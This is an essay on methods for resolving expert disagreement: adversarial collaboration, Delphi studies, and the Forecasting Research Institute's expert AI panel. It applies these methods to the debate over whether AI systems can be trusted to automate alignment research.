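When scientists disagree, one side usually publishes a critique, the other replies, and the first may answer the reply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought this did little good. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), he lamented that disputes without structure or standards were needlessly acrimonious.

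Kahneman wanted opponents to design and run the deciding study together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, called this adversarial collaboration and published a protocol for it. Its main steps are:

1. Someone who is tempted to write a critique proposes a joint study instead. If the disagreement is deep, the opponents ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, settle arguments about the design and collect the data.
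2. They agree on the details of a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and explains how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, since people who dislike a result often have good ideas about what was wrong with the test.
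4. They commit themselves to publishing together, whatever the result. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit.
5. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating.
6. They work quickly and to deadlines, because delays tend to cause quarrels.

The participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk carried out the second step in great detail, but they had no experiment to run afterwards.

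Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new in their 2001 paper. Four months later, they apologised in an *Erratum* after Edwin Locke told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

### Conflicts that opponents explained

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people try harder to reach a goal if they help to set it. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, published by SIOP, the professional society for organisational psychologists, Latham argued that taking part in setting a goal makes no substantial difference to commitment or performance, while Erez argued that it does. Both had experiments to support them. With Locke as mediator, they went through each other's studies and then ran a series of new experiments together.

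Latham and Erez traced their conflicting results mainly to how their experimenters had assigned goals to people who had no say in them. Latham's experimenters gave a reason for the goal and encouraged people to reach it, while Erez's stated it curtly. An assigned goal worked about as well as one that people had helped to set if it came with a reason, but not if it was simply stated. Each side's results were correct for its own procedure, but each had drawn too broad a conclusion from them.

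A dispute about money and happiness ended in a similar way, without any new data. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey and reported that Americans' happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected 1.7 million reports of how they felt at that moment.

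*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) starts from the premise that both findings were valid. Killingsworth and Kahneman agreed that they had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method measured it better, so they looked for both patterns in his data. They guessed that an unhappy minority becomes less unhappy with income only up to a point, while everyone else's happiness keeps rising.

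They also had to specify the income at which happiness should level off. After adjusting for inflation, they compared incomes below and above $100,000. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, a scale on which every doubling of income counts the same.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
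| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15–20%. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above an income of $100,000, such as bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Neither side had expected this, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

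They could then explain both mistakes. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone had smiled a lot the day before. High earners' answers averaged 89% of the maximum, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish the happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test on which nearly all healthy people get full marks. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the steeper rise among the happiest people offset the levelling off among the least happy.

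The agreement covers only the people who took part, and Deaton was not among them. The paper warns against assuming that he endorses its conclusions. The effects are also small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

### Conflicts that opponents only narrowed

The 2001 paper grew out of a dispute about the "Linda problem". People read a description of Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people make this error because they judge probability by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

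Other psychologists argued that the error disappears when people estimate numbers, for instance how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky found that it persisted when one group estimated the number of bank tellers and another estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" can also add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" to rule out that reading. Hertwig predicted the error would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman predicted it would remain. Barbara Mellers arbitrated.

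In the first experiment, people also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig's additional experiment removed this extra category, and Kahneman's included five extra categories. The table shows the average estimates out of 100 women.

| What people estimated | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
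| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, a pattern none of the three researchers expected. If they had stopped after one experiment, they would not have learned that the extra categories mattered.

They still disagreed about the reason. Kahneman thought comparing categories makes people picture a typical member, while a single question makes them think more analytically. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but hardly changed those for his version of the combination. Researchers could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing which categories to include.

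Twenty years later, in 2021, a group of outsiders, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the study with 1,032 people and reported the results in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Participants made the error again with Linda, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation, but they made no such error with a similar story about a man called James.

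Sometimes opponents first have to agree on what a word means. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, or whether extremists on both sides do. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and dropped every one that any opponent considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

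In two studies with 6,181 participants in total, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Bowes and colleagues agreed that broad claims of a strong link were probably unwarranted. But they had chosen not to set a minimum effect size in advance, so each could still decide whether this one was large enough to support a theory.

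Optimists and pessimists about bootstrapping have a similar problem with the term "alignment research". They could also eliminate measures until they found one everyone accepts, although it might cover only a small part of what either side cares about.

### A test that both theories survived

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger project. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* associates with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability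 to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories and a neutral team registered their predictions in advance, along with what would count as a pass or a failure. The neutral team then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity in 120 people with functional MRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

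| What the team examined | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what someone sees | The prefrontal cortex | Mainly the back of the brain | The type of image was detectable in both regions, but its orientation was mostly detectable only at the back |
| What happens while an image is visible | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | No prefrontal burst when it disappeared; activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation faded |
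| Which areas synchronise | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one fitted workspace theory better |

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Tononi helped to write, sets out another test of both theories, this time in mice and non-human primates.

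The theories could survive because the experiment tested only their claims about the brain. The mathematical or computational ideas at their core are hard to test directly, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist can keep these ideas while revising the claims about the brain. Supporters of integrated information theory can also blame limited data for their theory's worst failure. The patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas relevant to its prediction about synchronisation, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

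Suppose a prediction has a 10% chance of failing if a theory is right and a 90% chance if the theory is wrong. After a failure, an observer who began at even odds should give the theory a 10% chance of being right. But if the prediction also depends on a doubtful assumption about the brain, it might have a 60% chance of failing even if the core theory is right. The observer should then still give the core theory a 40% chance of being right.

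*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, identifies a related difficulty. To compare theories, researchers need tests whose results each theory predicts. Theories that address different questions may need extra assumptions to produce these predictions, so their supporters have little confidence in them. The tests everyone can agree on may therefore concern only peripheral parts of the theories.

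### What participants say about changing their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 projects and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. They received replies from 29 people, who had worked on 13 projects. Of these people, 10 (34%) reported a change, 7 (24%) reported none, and 12 (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

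The question covered both sides, so some of the people who reported a change may have meant mainly their opponents. Nobody said that the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would take part in such a project again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

The sample probably makes the method look better than it is. Everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project, and they were describing their own changes of mind from memory. Tetlock and Clark also advocate the method. Replication Index's blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that these projects do not overcome human biases and often end with the participants agreeing only that more research is needed.

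A participant who barely changes their mind may be responding correctly to an inconclusive result. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. To distinguish stubbornness from a reasonable response, future projects could ask participants beforehand for their probabilities and how much each possible result would change them. After the results, they could ask for the probabilities again and compare the actual change with the predicted one.

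The participants recommend choosing opponents who are willing to learn, finding an arbiter whom both sides trust, and writing an agreement that is almost like a contract. They also suggest including junior researchers, who have less invested in either theory. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favour a side.

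### Help from AI

Language models can do some of the preparation for an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), used them in a dispute about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate it, and the two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

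The models organised the competing claims, helped to identify the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined these drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of participants' communities. Participants overestimated more when the minority group shown was also a minority where the participants lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

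The researchers did not compare this project with one that had no AI assistance, so it is unclear how much the models contributed to the agreement. They suggest that an AI tool could also serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. This would be harder in a dispute about bootstrapping, because many pessimists doubt that people can rely on an AI system's judgement about alignment.

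### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman also collaborated with the psychologist Gary Klein, without running a new experiment. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters, nurses and other professionals whose quick judgements are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), subtitled "A failure to disagree", they concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

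- The environment is regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably indicate what will happen.
- The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, in learning what those signs mean.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and experienced ones sometimes recognise an infection before a blood test detects it, whereas people who forecast political events many years ahead meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure of skilled and unskilled judgements. A professional may be skilled at some tasks and not at others without noticing the difference.

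An alignment researcher who has run hundreds of training experiments and seen the results within days may have a good sense of which ideas will work on current models. No one has had comparable feedback on systems much smarter than their overseers, because there is no safe way to get it. Even an experienced researcher's strong feeling that bootstrapping will work, or that it will fail, is therefore weak evidence, so researchers on both sides have to rely on arguments that others can examine.

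### What the successful collaborations had in common

The psychologists who resolved their disagreements could get the relevant evidence while they were working together. Latham and Erez could vary their instructions and see what happened, Killingsworth already had the data that he and Kahneman needed, and Kahneman and Klein could draw on decades of research into expert judgement. The participants in the AI risk collaboration were arguing about a catastrophe that might happen at any time before 2100, and no experiment could show them the outcome.

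The opponents in these successful cases also accepted that the other side's findings were real, so they could look for the conditions under which each finding held, and nobody had to abandon a whole theory. Ferrante and colleagues had plenty of new data, but they were testing rival explanations of the same thing, and the data were only indirect evidence about the core claims of either theory.

Parts of the bootstrapping dispute resemble the one about goal setting. Suppose one laboratory finds that reviewers catch most of the errors in research by AI agents, and another finds that reviewers miss most. The two could exchange materials and procedures to find out whether the difference comes from the kind of error, the reviewers' expertise or the time they had.

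The dispute over whether alignment methods will keep working on much smarter systems is more like the one about consciousness. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on an experiment with current models, but whoever dislikes the result could reasonably object that those models are only a stand-in for smarter ones. If they followed the 2001 protocol, both would have to state before the experiment how much its result would change their minds.

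## Delphi studies and standing expert panels

A Delphi study collects the judgement of a group of experts who never meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The group is larger than in an adversarial collaboration, where a few opponents know each other's names and often have reputations to defend. *Group Judgment Technology*, which describes a research project led by Norman Dalkey, one of Delphi's inventors, recommends the method for questions that, like bootstrapping, lack good data and well-tested theories.

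### The first study

Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

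The experts' first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Dalkey and Helmer sent out five questionnaires, about a week apart. They asked each expert which factors mattered and what further information would help, and passed useful data and considerations on to the others without revealing who had raised them. By the end, the estimates ran from 167 to 360, and the ratio of highest to lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2.2.

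The government kept the study secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as finding the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. By then RAND was using the method for long-range forecasts, and it soon settled into a standard form. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires:

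1. Each expert gives an estimate, such as the year in which some technology will exist.
2. The experts see the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. They may revise their own answers, and anyone outside that range either moves or gives a reason for staying.
3. The experts see the new range and the reasons for the extreme answers. They revise again, and anyone who still disagrees with the majority explains why its arguments fail.
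4. The experts see these counterarguments and give a final estimate. The median becomes the group's answer.

Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member, and it lets them change their minds without embarrassment. In *Delphi*, Dalkey expected some spread to remain at the end, so he summarised the group's opinion with a statistic rather than aiming for unanimity.

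### Agreement without accuracy

The bomb study produced agreement, but nobody could check whether the answer was right. The two are easy to confuse, because convergence makes the average panelist more accurate even if the group has learned nothing. For a group that estimates a quantity,

average squared error of the members = (squared error of the group's average) + (variance of the members' estimates)

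If everyone moves towards the average, the variance and the typical member's error both shrink. The group's average stays the same, and anyone could have calculated it after the first round.

Suppose five researchers estimate the percentage of errors in AI-written alignment papers that human reviewers catch, and the true figure is 70%. The table shows four possible sets of answers. In the last three, each researcher who changes their answer moves it halfway to the first-round average of 40%.

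| | Estimates (%) | Group average | Points from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Everyone moves | 25, 30, 35, 50, 60 | 40 | 30 |
| The two most accurate stay | 25, 30, 35, 60, 80 | 46 | 24 |
| The two least accurate stay | 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 | 35 | 35 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the group's answer, the spread halves from 70 points to 35, but the answer does not improve. A Delphi study improves on simple averaging only if the panelists who hold out tend to be right, or if the exchange of reasons reveals something the panel had missed.

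Harold Sackman, a RAND colleague of Dalkey's, was not convinced that this happens. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he concluded that the method was unreliable in principle and probably in practice too. He recommended replacing it with properly tested questionnaires, and would have kept it only as an informal aid to thinking.

### What the experiments found

Researchers can test the Delphi method on questions whose answers they know but the panel doesn't. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports a series of RAND experiments in which estimates converged in most cases, mostly between the first and second rounds. Accuracy also improved over the rounds on questions whose answers Dalkey could check. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) found that, more often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

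Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). They counted how many studies favoured each method:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging individual answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The review published with *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of combining judgements. Its count of study results also leaves out how large the gains were. The introduction points out that few studies had tested the method's validity and that these often failed to describe the relevant conditions. Many of the experiments used students answering almanac questions. A student who vaguely remembers a country's population can learn from other students' guesses, but alignment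 researchers estimating the chance that a superhuman system can be trusted may have no comparable knowledge to pool.

The usual explanation for Delphi's successes is that people who know the answer hold out while those who are guessing drift towards the median. Helmer noticed something similar in 1967 when people with extreme answers had to justify them. Those without strong convictions moved towards the middle, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their answers and defended them. But holding out depends on how sure someone feels, so it helps only where the more confident people also know more. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition, that may not be true of bootstrapping, and the researchers who hold out could just as well be the most stubborn.

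In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had people make forecasts and then revise them after seeing other people's reasons, only a statistical summary, or nothing new. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A Delphi study that feeds back only averages will therefore tend to report more convergence, which readers may mistake for a better result.

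Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed how much of the change in answers between rounds can be conformity. In a Delphi study they reported in 1971, participants rated possible goals for the University of Virginia's school of education. The participants at first rated one goal below average. Cyphert and Gant then told them, falsely, that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round the participants rated it well above average, though no one had given them a reason to think better of it. Cyphert and Gant concluded that the technique can shape opinion as well as collect it.

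Goals are partly a matter of taste, so people may give way on them more easily than on facts. Still, the experiment would be simple to repeat with alignment researchers. The organisers could randomly assign panelists to see only the true median, only the reasons without numbers, or only their own earlier answers. If the group that saw the median moved as far as the group that saw reasons, most of the convergence in an ordinary Delphi study on alignment would probably be conformity. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who expected to be swayed by their own camp's opinions, might be especially prone to conformity.

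### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

RAND's researchers found that in a few cases a panel's answers gathered around two values instead of converging on one, as though the panel contained two schools of thought. In a 1967 paper quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Helmer wrote that the exercise was still useful in such cases because it clarified the reasoning behind each position.

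A median is a poor summary of such a panel. If half the members give bootstrapping a 10% chance of working and half give it 90%, the midpoint is 50%, which nobody believes. Many Delphi studies instead ask members whether they agree with a list of statements, and report consensus if agreement passes some threshold, often 75%. When members belong to rival schools, the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 90% of optimists and 20% of pessimists accept the statement "current methods are good enough to begin automating alignment research". A panel of 16 optimists and four pessimists would reach 76% agreement, and the organisers would announce a consensus. A panel of ten optimists and ten pessimists would reach only 55%, even though the views within each group are the same.

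Murray Turoff, who later edited a handbook of the method with Harold Linstone, *The Delphi Method*, proposed a different version in 1970. A policy Delphi tries to bring out the strongest opposing views on a question and the reasons for them. Turoff thought that on a policy question there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees. The organisers work through the following stages:

1. They settle which issues the panel should consider.
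2. They list the options, and panelists add any that are missing.
3. Panelists state their initial positions, typically by rating how desirable, feasible and important each option is and how confident they are in the arguments for it.
4. The organisers look for the items on which the ratings split, and ask people on each side for their reasons.
5. Panelists judge those reasons, including the ones they disagree with.
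6. Panelists reconsider the options.

The separate ratings help show what researchers disagree about. Two researchers may both oppose handing safety assessments over to AI systems, one because they think it would not work and the other because they think it would work well enough to encourage companies to race ahead. If asked only whether they support the plan, both would say no. Evidence that AI systems assess safety accurately might change the first researcher's mind but make the second more worried.

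Anonymity would let panelists disagree with their colleagues without a public break, which is a different reason for using it from RAND's. Many of the people who know most about automated alignment work for companies that plan to use it. An employee who doubts the plan could say so, as could a well-known pessimist who has come to think it might work. However, the field is small, and panelists may recognise each other's arguments. The organisers can reduce this problem by rewriting the arguments in a common style and letting each panelist check the new version of their own.

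The policy Delphi has no measure of success comparable to accuracy, so its organisers can present any well-organised list of disagreements as a good outcome. They also choose which arguments go forward and how to word them, so an organiser who favours one school can weaken the other's case without meaning to. This is a good reason to have an optimist and a pessimist run the study together.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

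A Delphi study lasts weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and the 2023 collaboration, has since set up a panel that answers new questions every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute publishes the results, so panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, but it does not immediately repeat a question to bring their forecasts closer together.

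The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and researchers at think tanks. The institute pays panelists partly for accuracy, which the tournament could do only for its nearer-term questions. Each question comes with background data and rules for deciding the answer. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

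Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists for the four professions, or 7%, had completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists in characteristics such as profession, which left the main results unchanged. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, for example if people who think AI is overhyped are less willing to spend 44 minutes a month on the surveys.

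The four professions hardly differ in their forecasts, but experts within each profession disagree widely. In the second survey, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. The idea is that

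total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual averages

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each expert's variance is 100, and the variance between their averages is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement contribute equally to the total variance. Across the panel's questions, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

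This puts a rough limit on what discussion could achieve. If the panelists talked until they all had the same central estimate but became no more certain, about half of the variation would remain. To remove it, they would need evidence that none of them has yet. Researchers could make the same calculation for bootstrapping if they asked optimists and pessimists for ranges as well as single numbers. A pessimist who thinks reviewers catch between 10% and 70% of errors disagrees less with an optimist who says 50% than their central estimates suggest.

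### Forecasting what the panel will say

Some of LEAP's questions have no outside measure, so the panel decides the answer later. One asked whether panelists would say in 2030 that they were living in a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report presented the results as the probability of each scenario. The institute revised the report after readers objected that a forecast of the panel's opinion is not the same as the probability of the scenario.

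For example, suppose every panelist is certain that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" in 2030 and 30% will choose "rapid". A reader who mistakes the 30% for a probability will wrongly conclude that the panel sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, when every panelist is sure that most of the panel will call the progress moderate.

The panel similarly counts artificial general intelligence as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A question about bootstrapping might also need such a rule, because researchers have no agreed measure of whether an AI system was aligned. But if panelists in 2035 still disagree for the same reasons as today, the vote will only show which school has more members on the panel.

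### How the forecasts changed

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The table shows the average answers of people who responded both times, nine months apart.

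| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters changed their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the two groups came closer on extinction because the experts lowered their estimates.

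Individual forecasts moved more than the averages did, in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, even though AI improved very quickly in the nine months between answers. Some may have learned something that made them doubt AI's effects on society. Others may have forgotten their earlier answer and given a new one that differed by chance. The institute could estimate how much of the change is noise by asking some panelists the same question again after a week.

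Events have already caught up, or nearly caught up, with two of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (asked in late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that a model completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 (asked in spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

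The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems then in the benchmark. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* noted that the four best earlier models had solved only one each but three between them, so the new model added two. Even so, experts had expected a score of 33% to take about five years. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, and their forecast now looks much better than the median.

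Both results come from the same rapid progress in programming, so they are closer to one surprise than two. They suggest that the panel's more cautious forecasts of AI's abilities deserve less weight than they did in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the cautious panelists are wrong about alignment.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

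| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2030 figure is close to that of the tournament's AI experts, and the 2050 figure is lower than theirs but higher than the superforecasters'. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, and the surveys were four years apart, so it is hard to say whether the panel's makeup or the intervening news explains the lower 2050 figure. That figure also fits the suspicion that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts.

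Panelists on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected it to frighten governments into action before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. In the bootstrapping debate, researchers similarly disagree about whether failures in weaker systems will warn people in time to correct their methods.

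In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Panelists who expected governments to step in early may therefore get no credit for being broadly right.

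### Questions close to bootstrapping

The institute designed its late 2025 survey, on AI research itself, to find out what panelists think of the possibility that AI systems improve AI so effectively that capabilities explode. The published highlights cover programming ability, hiring, company valuations and data centres. These all bear on how quickly capabilities might grow, but a panelist could forecast them all correctly and have no view on whether AI systems can do good alignment research. The highlights of the later surveys on timelines, risks and benefits have no forecast on that question either.

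A smaller pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the subject. It gave eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters hypothetical results about what AI systems can do, then asked how much AI would speed up AI research and how this would affect society. METR ran the pilot because people who accept the same measurements still disagree about what they imply, which is also a problem with the Anthropic experiments. Eighteen people are too few to show what the field thinks, but the format would suit questions about bootstrapping. For instance, panelists could forecast how likely a safety assessment is to be right if reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, and if they catch 40%.

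LEAP could ask the same people such questions every year and record who changed their mind and after which event. It would have to add people, because alignment researchers are a small part of a panel meant to represent the experts whom policymakers consult, and a median across economists and computer scientists would be little help in understanding a dispute that most of them have never followed. LEAP would learn more from a separate group of perhaps 30 optimists and 30 pessimists who answer the same questions alongside the main panel.

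AI systems may soon take part too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found the best AI forecasters statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its forecasting benchmark. In September it launched a dashboard on which several language models estimate the risk of catastrophes from AI and update their estimates as news comes in. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them, though the company maintains the pool of superforecasters and so has an interest in that conclusion.

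The models' record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolved soon. But models, unlike people, can start afresh each time, so researchers could run the same Delphi study on bootstrapping hundreds of times with the same models, changing only the feedback. They could then measure how far false medians shift the answers and whether good arguments shift them further.

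## Writing questions that would change minds about bootstrapping

A forecasting exercise needs good questions to be useful, but the 2023 adversarial collaboration found only a few good cruxes among about 250 suggestions. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested a more direct way of finding cruxes, which researchers could use to study the disagreement about bootstrapping.

### Finding cruxes by interview

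A conditional tree is a diagram of what would change someone's mind. It starts with a person's forecast of a distant outcome and branches wherever a nearer event would raise or lower that forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used such trees to find informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour:

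1. The interviewee estimates the probability of extinction.
2. The interviewee suggests events that could happen by a nearby date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate the most. Each event has to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee picks the best suggestion and says what the probability of extinction would be if it came true.
4. They repeat this for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

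Many of the experts said the format made them think in new ways. The institute's staff, rather than the experts, worked out the exact wording afterwards and ended up with 75 questions.

Eight superforecasters, all skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, and later about 20 minutes on each of 13. McCaslin and colleagues used their answers to calculate each question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum, as in the 2023 collaboration. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews averaged about 1.2% of the maximum, nine times as much as the platform questions.

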